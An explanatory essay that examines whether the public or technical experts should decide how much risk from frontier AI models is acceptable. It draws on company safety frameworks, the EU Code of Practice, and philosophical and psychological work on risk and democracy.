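# Who Should Decide How Much AI Risk Is Acceptable: the Public or the Experts?

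## What is being decided, and who decides it now?

Acceptable risk is the amount of possible harm that a person, company or government accepts in return for a benefit. Regulators of aircraft, ships and nuclear plants have worked with stated levels of acceptable risk for decades. In artificial intelligence the question is newer, and it comes up mostly when a company is about to release a powerful model. Such a model can help many people do useful work, but it may also help a few of them attack computer networks or make biological weapons. Some argue that the people who would bear the harm should decide whether the release goes ahead, while others argue that only people who understand the models can judge whether they are safe.

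In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block work in dangerous areas of biology and cybersecurity. The system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, describes Claude Mythos 5 as the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that models of this class "pose a substantial risk of uplift", meaning they could make an attacker noticeably more capable. It also wrote that the safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release", though stricter than ideal, so they would sometimes block harmless requests.

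The remark about uplift is a risk assessment, an estimate of how likely a harm is and how large it would be, and testers can be right or wrong about it. "Robust enough" also involves risk acceptance, which means deciding that an estimated risk may be taken, given what is gained and who bears it. Tests can measure how often a safeguard fails, but they cannot determine how many failures are tolerable in exchange for wide access, or how many honest biologists a company should turn away to stop one dangerous answer. Anthropic's own people decided both, and Anthropic divided the next version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, along the same line.

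### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Fable 5 was one when it came out, but which models qualify changes as new ones are released. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, and newer models have since surpassed all three.

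The distinction between two sorts of limit comes from the same paper. One of them, a risk threshold, is a stated limit on the probability and size of harm above which a model may not be released. Other industries have long had risk thresholds. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

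A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. Developers use these thresholds instead of estimating risk directly. OpenAI's 2025 framework has one for models that speed up AI research. A model crosses it if it makes possible a generation's worth of improvement (about the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. This threshold describes an ability fairly exactly, but it doesn't estimate how many people might be harmed or how probable the harm is. Capability and risk are easy to confuse, and OpenAI itself used to call its capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

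Koessler and colleagues would like companies to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company would first state how much harm, at what probability, is too much. It would then build a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to the harm. In one such path, a terrorist group gets usable instructions, produces a weapon and releases it, and people die. The company would then set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk passes the limit. Day to day, it would test against the capability threshold, because tests of ability are much more reliable than estimates of risk. Risk is hard to estimate because there is little data from past incidents, and because companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence on who might want to misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise that risk thresholds should, for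 now, inform decisions without settling them.

Marginal risk is the amount by which a model raises a risk above some baseline. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a company that deploys a system might accept an increase of 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand, in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. They insist on absolute increases because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Choosing the baseline is harder. It could be a world without AI, or the world as it is now, including every competitor's models. A company that uses the current world as its baseline can find that its own model adds little risk, however high the total risk has become.

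Some regulators in other fields have set acceptable risk levels by looking at the risks people already take, such as driving, or by doing a cost-benefit analysis, but most seem to have copied the figure from another industry. Many have settled on one in a million per year for the risk that an individual dies, but they have not converged on a figure for accidents that kill a thousand people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of such accidents ranges from one in a million per year, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, down to one in a hundred billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Some of that 100,000-fold gap may reflect different benefits and costs of prevention, but it is still hard to explain as a disagreement about engineering.

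The paper attributes the difficulty to three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of making a system safer should count, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. It encourages companies to experiment with risk thresholds now, but calls regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define them. It also notes that a regulator can involve the public, as American nuclear regulators did through consultation in the 1980s.

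### Who could hold the decision

"The public" and "the experts" each refer to several different decision-makers. Democratic authority, the public's right to decide, has three main forms. An elected executive, such as a president or a cabinet, can delay or allow the release of an AI system. A legislature can write a limit on risk into law, or at least a duty to have one, as the European Union's did in the AI Act of 2024. Citizens can also deliberate themselves, most fully in a citizens' assembly, where residents chosen by lot to represent the population hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Such an assembly may have no power, even if it expresses the public's considered view very well. A president has the power to act but may decide within a week without knowing what voters think.

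Technocratic authority gives the right to decide to people chosen for their expertise. They may be company staff, like those who cleared Fable 5. They may also be scientists and engineers in a public agency. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Or they may be members of an outside scientific body, such as the EU's Scientific Panel of Independent Experts.

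Company staff fit the definition of experts least well. The people who test a model hold their jobs because of what they know, but the executives who approve its release also have a business to run, and they have the power to decide because the company owns the model. An agency scientist has no such business interest and works under a statute that a legislature passed and can change. Reasons for leaving decisions to experts are therefore not enough to justify leaving them to developers.

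### Who holds it today

AI developers mostly decide how much risk is acceptable. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define those thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways. Twelve companies have since published safety frameworks, which state the thresholds a developer uses and what it will do when a model reaches them. One is Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose stated aim is for the company's models to do more good than harm from the perspective of the world at large. That is quite an ambitious rule for accepting risk. Someone at Anthropic has to judge what counts as a benefit to the world, and how much benefit makes up for a danger to people who never used the product.

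Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company's leadership "is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks." Anthropic's policy from the same year gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer.

Evaluators scored the 2025 versions of the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the developer consults the public, or seeks guidance from regulators where available, when it sets its risk tolerance. Eleven companies got 0%: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Google DeepMind got 10%, the mark for a company that barely acknowledges a practice in its framework. Even that looks generous, because it rests on mentions of "relevant high-quality research" and "information shared through industry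 forums", neither of which refers to the public or regulators.

These marks are based on documents, and a company may well talk to officials without writing that into its policy. The evaluators also knowingly chose a standard above current practice. But a consultation has to be visible to people outside the company to be meaningfully public.

The same frameworks give an idea of what companies choose when they choose alone. All twelve scored 0% on fully stating a risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. A few say what they count as severe. xAI sets its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The two thresholds differ by at least a factor of ten on deaths and a hundred on money, and neither company has published the probability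 at which it would stop.

Some of the limits also depend on what rivals do. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already released something as dangerous without them, reasoning that it would add little to the risk. Google DeepMind added a similar allowance for marginal risk in the third version of its framework, and Meta's threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. One argument for these provisions is that a company that holds back alone may be overtaken by a more careless one, leaving the world no safer. But if every company reasons that way, the limit on acceptable risk rises without anyone deciding that it should.

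Companies can also rewrite the policies. In February, Anthropic (2026) presented the third version of its policy as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. That version also moved away from the earlier commitment to pause development unilaterally. But according to the commentator Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it adds risk reports every three to six months, in which the company is supposed to be candid about absolute risk even where its own marginal contribution is slight.

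Governments have begun to intervene in this arrangement. The US government started to review new models before release in 2026, and state disclosure laws such as California's require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper, because it requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, roughly those that could cause large-scale harm. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

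The Code still leaves its signatories to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they describe and justify their own criteria. For each of the main systemic risks, they define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They add a safety margin in case tests miss something, people get round the safeguards, or the model's abilities improve after testing. They may go ahead only if they themselves determine that the risk is acceptable. The chapter gives no figure for acceptable risk, and its example of a numerical estimate contains only placeholders, "X-Y%" by "X-Y EUR damage".

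The Code does add rules on when providers set their criteria and who sees them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET (2025), stresses that providers must fix their criteria in advance, which stops them from loosening their tolerance when a launch is near. I would put less weight on this than CSET does if providers didn't also have to document their decisions. Signatories can update a framework, but they have to log how and why, and the EU's AI Office receives the unredacted text and a detailed justification for each release.

 

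The public has a small role in these decisions. A signatory's framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outside input, including from governments, affects the decision to proceed, so a company can comply by stating that none does. The chapter lists lay interviews, surveys and community consultations among optional methods for gathering information about a risk, alongside web searches and literature reviews. These methods let ordinary people supply evidence about a model's effects, but not decide whether those effects are tolerable.

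The Commission has had powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026, the enforcement start date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It could in principle use these powers against a company whose risk limit it thought too loose. But it would have to argue that the company's justification was poor, because the Commission has no limit of its own to cite.

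### What remains unsettled

Changing who decides would not by itself produce a usable limit. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed each stage of risk management for frontier AI and found problems with the criteria for accepting risk. Capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often leave out what makes it likely, such as who is trying to cause it. They also work badly for harms that capability tests don't reveal, including harms to fundamental rights. Developers measure marginal risk against human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. Because these baselines shift, total risk can rise across the industry without anyone noticing.

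Adding risks together is no easier. Suppose a model is acceptable on cyberattacks and weapons, somewhat worrying on manipulation, and discriminatory in a way that is hard to measure. Companies' frameworks mostly judge each risk separately, and Ziosi and colleagues find no agreed method for judging them together, or even for deciding whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Some industries let a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another. This seems unlikely to work when the risks are as different as a financial loss and a violation of someone's rights.

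The review sorts its open problems by type, and one type is a lack of scientific or technical consensus. None of the five problems it lists under setting acceptance criteria and determining acceptance is of that type. The review classes them as conflicts with established risk management or as failures to apply agreed practice. This classification is a judgement, and better measurement would surely help with several of the five. Still, it suggests that more research on the models will not be enough to settle what risk is acceptable. The review also names who should work on each problem. It names developers for all five, and affected members of the public only for the problem of tying the criteria to actual harms.

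## Why might acceptable risk be a question of values for the public?

If better measurement will not settle how much AI risk is acceptable, someone has to decide what matters more. Several arguments for leaving that decision to the public rest on different premises, so a person can reject one and still accept another.

Political theorists commonly defend democracy on three grounds: it makes the use of power legitimate, it respects people as moral equals, and many people together may know more than a few. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) apply all three to AI in *Democratic AI is Possible*, and treat the release of a new model as one decision that a democratic process could make, subject to a company veto. The case for a public limit on risk needs only legitimacy and equality, so it could hold even if the public knew much less than the experts.

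### What measurement leaves open

Suppose one technology kills 1,000 people every year. Another normally kills nobody, but each year it has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people. Multiplying each toll by its probability gives an expected 1,000 deaths a year for both. Over a century, the first technology kills 100,000 people, while the second has about a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a billion and otherwise kills nobody.

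A person who could ban only one of the two technologies might reasonably choose either. The deaths from the first are certain, while the second will almost surely never hurt anybody. But the world can carry on with 1,000 deaths a year, and it might never recover from a billion at once. Part of this disagreement is about facts, because a billion sudden deaths would cause famine and disorder that kill more people, and a careful analyst would count those deaths too. But even if the billion already includes them, two people could agree on every number and still disagree about which technology to ban.

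The best argument against giving extra weight to catastrophes is serious, but it is a moral argument. If every life counts the same, a government should save as many lives as it can with the money it has, and be indifferent between two options with equal expected deaths. A special dread of catastrophe would then lead to more deaths, by drawing money away from ordinary hazards where it would save more people. No test of a technology could show that only the expected number of deaths matters.

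The moral assumption is easy to miss because it is built into the technical term "risk". The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that in professional risk analysis, the word usually means probability multiplied by severity. Researchers who study risk perception then treat this product as the "objective" risk and compare the public's "subjective" judgements with it. Someone who would rather accept 1,000 certain deaths than a tiny chance of a billion then seems to have made a factual mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who reject the technical definitions as too narrow.

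Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that became the book *Acceptable Risk* in 1981, treated the problem as a choice between options. Strictly speaking, people accept a risk only as part of an option, because the option has benefits and the alternatives look worse. A patient may accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying in an operation to remove a tumour but refuse the same chance in cosmetic surgery. So no probability is acceptable in itself, and a limit that suits one technology may be wrong for another with smaller benefits or safer substitutes. Fischhoff and colleagues examined three ways of deciding: leaving it to professionals, copying the levels of risk that society has tolerated before, and using formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis. All three involve values. For instance, past tolerance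 is a good guide only if people knew about the old risks and had some choice about them.

*Science and Trans-Science* (1972), by the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, uses "trans-science" for questions that people can put to science but that science cannot answer. Most of his examples are questions of fact. American regulators at the time allowed the public a yearly radiation dose of about 150 millirems, which might raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Testing that by experiment at 95% confidence would take 8 billion mice. Engineers had put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at something like one in ten million per reactor per year, and checking that directly would mean running a thousand reactors for 10,000 years. Policy also depends on what particular individuals will do, which social science predicts badly. Weinberg's example was Kennedy having to guess at Khrushchev's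 behaviour during the Cuban missile crisis. Whether some group will use an AI model to build a weapon is a similar question.

But the public does not gain a right to decide just because science cannot answer a question of fact. In a letter to *Minerva*, which had published the article, a correspondent complained that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The letter was also titled *Science and Trans-Science*. The distinction matters for AI because the tests are still new, and if the public's claim to decide rested on ignorance, it would weaken every time they improved.

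In the case of the supersonic airliner, Weinberg thought that science had already settled whether more sunlight causes more skin cancer, and had partly settled what the aircraft's exhaust would do to the ozone layer. But even if every factual question had an answer, whether to build the aircraft would still depend on what else the money could buy and on ethical and aesthetic values. Where people disagree on those, he wrote, "the process of decision must be political."

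Weinberg found a real disagreement of this sort in reactor design. American reactors had containment shells to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Until shortly before he wrote, Soviet pressurised-water reactors had none, because Soviet engineers thought such an accident was not credible and doubted that a shell would hold if it were severe enough. The two sides disagreed about engineering, but also about what Weinberg called "how safe is safe enough". He preferred the American answer, and thought public debate had done good to the extent that it had produced that answer. But he also noticed that each unlikely accident sounded more plausible once people discussed it in public, and that American reactors ended up with safety system piled on safety system.

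A question of values doesn't necessarily belong to the public, since a government could let people who have studied ethics decide it. But moral philosophers disagree about whether only the expected total matters, so they have no settled answer to give. They can clarify the choice, but someone else still has to make it.

### Risks that people did not choose

Unlike a rock climber, who takes a risk for her own sake, a company that releases a dangerous AI model imposes a risk on everyone, including people who have never heard of the company. The second argument is that people have a moral claim against anyone who exposes them to serious harm without their agreement, and so are owed a say in the decision. Democratic theorists have a closely related rule, the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a part in making it. Weinberg came close to it when he wrote of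 public debates about technology that "everyone, in some sense, has a right to be heard." But a right to be heard is weaker than a right to decide, and the argument needs a further step to get from one to the other.

The philosopher Martin Smith (2024) observes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that a man who makes toast runs a tiny risk of starting a fire that kills his neighbour. If people had a right against every such risk, hardly anyone could do anything.

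The natural fix is to set a threshold, so that perhaps people have a claim only against risks above, say, one in 500,000. Smith describes two cases that this rule gets wrong. In the first, a man picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at his sleeping neighbour. Each revolver has six chambers, so the chance of killing the neighbour is one in 600,000. The rule permits this, though anyone would be entitled to stop the man by force. In the second, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. He can dump it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, giving that neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river with a million people downstream, giving each of them a one-in-a-million chance. The rule favours the river, even though the chance that somebody comes to harm there is nearly two in three.

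The river is the better comparison for AI. At the usual regulatory limit, a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, a chemical plant with 10,000 neighbours would kill about one of them a century. A technology that imposed the same risk on all eight billion people would kill about 8,000 a year, even though each person's risk would be within the limit.

Smith considers a reply from the philosopher David McCarthy, who accepts that every imposed risk infringes a right but argues that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. Smith objects that this makes rights very easy to override, if wanting toast is enough to justify a small risk of burning down a neighbour's house. He prefers to distinguish harms that are improbable from harms that are abnormal, meaning that they would need some special explanation if they happened. A toaster fire that destroyed the house next door would need one,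 but if someone picked the only loaded revolver from a large pile and pulled the trigger, the shot would not, even though it was improbable. An AI safeguard that testers know fails once in a thousand attempts looks more like the revolver, because nobody would need a special explanation when a dangerous request got through.

Hansson offers a more direct argument for giving the public a say. In his view, everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others, but the right gives way if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Using a toaster easily meets this condition, since neighbours may all use toasters and are better off for it. Driving probably meets it too. It is harder to tell whether a frontier model does. Hardly anyone could impose a comparable risk on its developer in return, and many people will bear the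 risk without using the product. They may still gain from it, through new medicines or cheaper goods. But they can speak with some authority about whether those gains are worth the danger to them, on terms they consider fair.

Even so, the say cannot be a veto. If every exposed person had to consent, a single refusal among eight billion would block any release. People can claim only a share in a collective decision, and those who lose the vote will still carry a risk they opposed. The all-affected principle also fits existing electorates badly. A release in California can affect people in Lagos and people not yet born, none of whom can vote for Congress. If the principle gives Americans a say over American companies, it gives one to many other people too.

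### Whose values get in

A small group that decides for everyone may unknowingly build its own values into definitions or technical assumptions. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) made this argument against its authors' own field, the study of human extinction and similar catastrophes. Carla Zoe Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, both leading institutions in that field.

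Cremer and Kemp object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in moving beyond human biology. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible in the universe, and so as many happy lives as possible. Strong longtermists hold that in some situations the best choice is the one with the best expected effects on the very distant future. These beliefs shape what counts as a disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. As Cremer and Kemp point out in the 2024 version of their paper, this puts extinction in a nuclear war in the same class as a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress. Many people who would dread extinction might be quite happy with that kind of life.

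Expected-value calculations can bring in values in the same way. Bostrom calculated that if there is even a 1% chance of 10⁵⁴ future lives, a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion people now. The calculation assumes that a possible person counts for as much as a living one, a moral premise many people would reject.

Cremer and Kemp give a more practical example from AI policy. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord considers AI the largest contributor to existential risk in the next hundred years. By their account, he nevertheless recommends safety research over delaying or stopping advanced AI. A reader who cared less about reaching a high-technology future could accept Ord's estimate of the danger and still prefer to delay or stop advanced AI.

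Some evidence suggests that these values are unusual, but it is thin. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were male. In a survey of philosophers, fewer than a quarter identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Neither figure is strong evidence of what most people want from the distant future, and Cremer and Kemp call for more research on it. They propose putting policy recommendations before deliberative assemblies and then waiting for approval from a wider pool of citizens, "as they will be the ones who will bear this risk." They expect voters to block extreme measures, and borrow the political theorist Hélène Landemore's argument that diverse groups make better decisions.

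Cremer (2021), in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely because they feared offending funders close to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that supports much of the field. Several funders replied under her post that they welcomed the criticism, and one offered money for more of it. Other replies addressed the paper's content. One commenter found it too broad, with more assertion than argument, and complained that it did not mention how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process.

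That last complaint is a good one, because an electorate may care too little about people who cannot vote, and a small group with unusual values may care about them more. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view can be correct, but argue that relying on it alone is risky when nobody knows which moral view is right. That justifies bringing in more people and making researchers state their assumptions openly, but giving citizens the final approval requires a further argument about who bears the risk.

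AI developers also differ from existential-risk scholars in having products to sell, so evidence about the scholars applies to them only loosely. But developers make the same kind of value judgment. OpenAI and xAI, for example, could not have determined from any test result how many deaths to count as severe harm.

### Who gains and who loses

A narrow group can also leave a question off the agenda. In Nextgov's *Experts alone can't handle AI* (2023), Dietram Scheufele, Dominique Brossard and Todd Newman describe the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists and policymakers discussed the future of research that moves genes from one organism to another, with almost no public involvement. They argue that with wider participation, cost and access would probably have come up alongside the science and the ethics, and today's gene-editing treatments for sickle-cell disease might have been affordable.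 That is a lot to expect from one meeting. It is more plausible that people who will be able to afford a technology are slow to ask whether others will.

A net total can also hide who benefits and who is harmed. Suppose an AI model will save 10,000 lives through better drugs and cause 1,000 deaths through attacks on hospitals. The net gain is 9,000 lives whether the people who die could have had the drugs or live in countries that cannot afford them. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* explains that, in expected-utility reasoning, a large enough gain to one person can always justify a loss to another, and exposing oneself to a danger is morally no different from exposing someone else. Taken literally, Anthropic's aim of doing more good than harm would likewise allow any harm to some people if others gained enough.

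The standard economic defence of adding up everyone's gains and losses is that if society chooses the option with the largest net benefit and compensates the losers through taxes or insurance, most people should come out ahead over many such decisions. This works reasonably well for money, but nobody can compensate the dead, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no later decisions to make up for the losses.

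The losers can also be impossible to identify. Hansson imagines three chemicals that each give cancer to five of every thousand people exposed. The first causes a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so everyone knows who the victims are. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%. A study can detect that increase, but no one can tell which of the fifteen or so patients per thousand would have been healthy without the chemical. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, too small an increase to distinguish from random variation. All three do equal harm, yet only the first chemical's victims could easily claim compensation. If poor medical advice from chatbots slightly raised the death rate from common diseases, its victims would be as hard to identify as those of the third chemical.

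Sharing a risk fairly can even make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a hazard to two people causes 0.2 deaths on average. If one person bears all of it, she has a 20% chance of dying and the other is safe. If they split it into independent risks of 10% each, the arrangement is fairer and the expected number of deaths is the same, but there is now a 1% chance that both die. Someone has to decide whether fairness is worth that 1%, and they could not settle the question by estimating the probabilities more precisely.

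Letting the public decide can still produce an unfair result, because a majority that expects most of the benefits can vote to put the risk on a minority or on foreigners. People who want the public to have a say may also distrust its representatives. The Nextgov article reports a 2020 survey in which 64.6% of American adults thought the public should have a say in how society applies science and technology. In another national survey that year, only 8.5% mostly or very much trusted Congress to keep society's best interest in mind on AI. So the distributive argument supports publishing who stands to gain and lose, and protecting those who lose, as much as it supports a vote.

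### The limit and the model

The public therefore has a good claim to set the limit, which means deciding how much harm is too much given its probability, who benefits and who bears the risk. But the arguments for that claim give no reason to think that the public can tell whether a particular model stays within the limit. Similarly, people who live near a reactor may be entitled to decide how rare a meltdown has to be, but a vote can't establish whether the emergency cooling system will flood the core with water if the normal supply fails. Weinberg worried about this after small-scale experiments at Idaho Falls had raised doubts about such systems and other experts had challenged the experiments. He thought that more tests and analysis would settle the matter, and feared that political pressure at licensing hearings would force a decision first.

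## Why might only technical experts be fit to judge?

People endangered by a decision have as much reason to want it made by someone who knows what they are doing as to want a say in it. If voters approved a dangerous AI model because they misunderstood the tests, the victims would include children, foreigners and people who had voted against it. If they banned a safe one, patients might wait years longer for a drug it would have helped find.

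### The right to a competent decision

The philosopher Jason Brennan built a general argument on this point, first in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) and later in *Against Democracy* (2016). He begins with juries. Suppose the jurors ignore the trial and convict, or convict because of a conspiracy theory or because the defendant is a Muslim. The state would wrong the defendant by enforcing the verdict, even if it were correct. The state also couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that most juries do better.

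Brennan draws a competence principle from such cases. It holds that when a decision imposes high stakes on people by force, competent and morally reasonable people must make it, and must do so competently. Voters help choose who holds power over others, so the principle covers them too. Brennan concludes that citizens should have to show some competence before voting, and he considers requiring an exam comparable to a driving test.

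Although the article is not about AI, it defends the principle partly on the ground that exposing people to undue risk is unjust. The case for giving the public a say over AI relies on nearly the same premise, so anyone who objects to a company putting strangers' lives at undue risk should also object to an inattentive electorate doing it.

A supporter of public decision-making could answer that a crowd is often right even when many of its members are wrong. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines this argument for decisions about which values an AI system should follow. The argument usually rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. When each voter is right 60% of the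 time, a majority of three voters is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But when each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Voters also don't judge independently if the same frightening film has influenced them all. Steingrüber and Baum think real votes almost never meet the theorem's original conditions, though there are versions with weaker conditions. They add that the theorem could also support majority decisions by a panel of experts.

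David Estlund, a philosopher who defends democracy, grants that some people know better than others what the law should be. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he argues that this does not give them a right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If knowing best were enough, the truth of Catholicism would entitle Catholics to govern everyone. Estlund thinks expertise can justify power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. Such people might well reject it, because a highly educated group may share a bias that nobody has yet thought to check for.

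Brennan answers that he claimed only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. He accepts Estlund's test and concedes that a voter exam seems to fail it, because reasonable people disagree about where competence begins. But he still thinks that letting incompetent people vote is the greater injustice. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that objections like Estlund's would rule out democracy as well. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed that a majority bosses people just as a panel of experts would. He also said that his question can sometimes have a satisfactory answer.

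Brennan's answer preserves his argument but makes it much less useful to a technocrat. A rule that disqualifies the incompetent doesn't establish who should decide instead, and it can disqualify experts too, because it requires moral reasonableness as well as knowledge. An engineer may know exactly how often a safeguard fails but be no better than a nurse at weighing the resulting deaths against the benefits. A legislature could satisfy the rule if it listened to the testers before setting a limit, but not if it overruled them on whether the safeguard works. So the argument from competence supports having experts assess the risk, but not giving them control over the decision.

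Governments can also give experts power without taking away anybody's vote. In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, Jeffrey defends rule by institutions with expertise in a non-political field when that field becomes politically important. She argues that governments increasingly hand urgent problems to such institutions because they outperform ordinary democratic decision-making. An AI safety agency with the power to block releases would be such an institution. It might well be better than a parliament at keeping risk below a limit, but nobody can measure how well it does this until the limit has been chosen.

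At the other extreme, a democrat could accept inaccurate decisions for the sake of legitimacy. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), which is about automated decision systems, describes this view and calls it sound in theory, but objects that it doesn't take the worry about expertise seriously enough. With a frontier model, a bad decision could kill a great many people, including people who had no vote.

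### Dread, novelty and vivid cases

People do not fear hazards in proportion to the deaths they cause. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes research in which several groups ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. The lay rankings depended more on how new and poorly understood a hazard seemed, and on dread, which is strongest for hazards that people cannot control and that could kill many at once. Frontier AI would probably score high on both.

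Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a Supreme Court justice, thought that the public's fears made American regulation wasteful. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) he described a lawsuit over a toxic waste site in New Hampshire, where the parties had done most of the cleanup and were fighting over another $9.3 million of work. The site was a swamp where no children played, but it was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. The extra work would have raised that to 245 days. Breyer proposed that a small group of civil servants, well insulated from politics, set priorities among risks.

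The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) for delegating decisions to politically insulated experts, who would use cost-benefit analysis. His reasons were that a vivid case can make a danger seem more common than it is, and that strong emotion can make people ignore probability. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), a review of the book, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected that people's fears also reflect their values, a pattern they call cultural cognition. For instance, people who prize free enterprise tend to doubt that industry is dangerous, while people who resent inequality tend to believe it is. They argued that disputes about nuclear power are therefore partly about what sort of society to have, and that expert cost-benefit analysis takes that question away from the public.

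Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answered that cultural cognition results from bounded rationality, the limits on how well people process information. People who pick up their fears from their group can still be wrong. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, replied that worldviews also affect experts' assessments of risk, and that dismissing the public's perceptions as errors is incompatible with a commitment to democracy.

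Sunstein is surely right about some of these fears. A voter who thinks a meltdown is a thousand times likelier than it is is making a factual error rather than expressing a value, even if her neighbours agree with her. But ignorance doesn't explain the whole gap between public and expert judgments of risk. Slovic reported that when researchers asked lay people to estimate yearly deaths, their answers were fairly close to the technical estimates. They still judged nuclear power riskier than the experts did, because they cared about more than how many people die each year.

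This argument comes closest to justifying expert control of the limit. If the public wanted a strict limit only because it had misjudged the probabilities, officials might serve people better by ignoring it. In a blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan suggested another defence of Sunstein that does not depend on the public being wrong. Technical language lets a society regulate risks without a fight over whose way of life the law endorses. *Fear of Democracy* also concedes that this might be the best case for Sunstein's programme. Politics would be quieter, but experts would then be choosing among those ways of life, and few people could see them do it.

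### How experts and the public see AI

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. The researchers wrote 71 short scenarios of what AI might do within ten years, ranging from creating many jobs to considering humans a threat. Each participant rated a random 15 on likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

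| Average rating | AI experts | German public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

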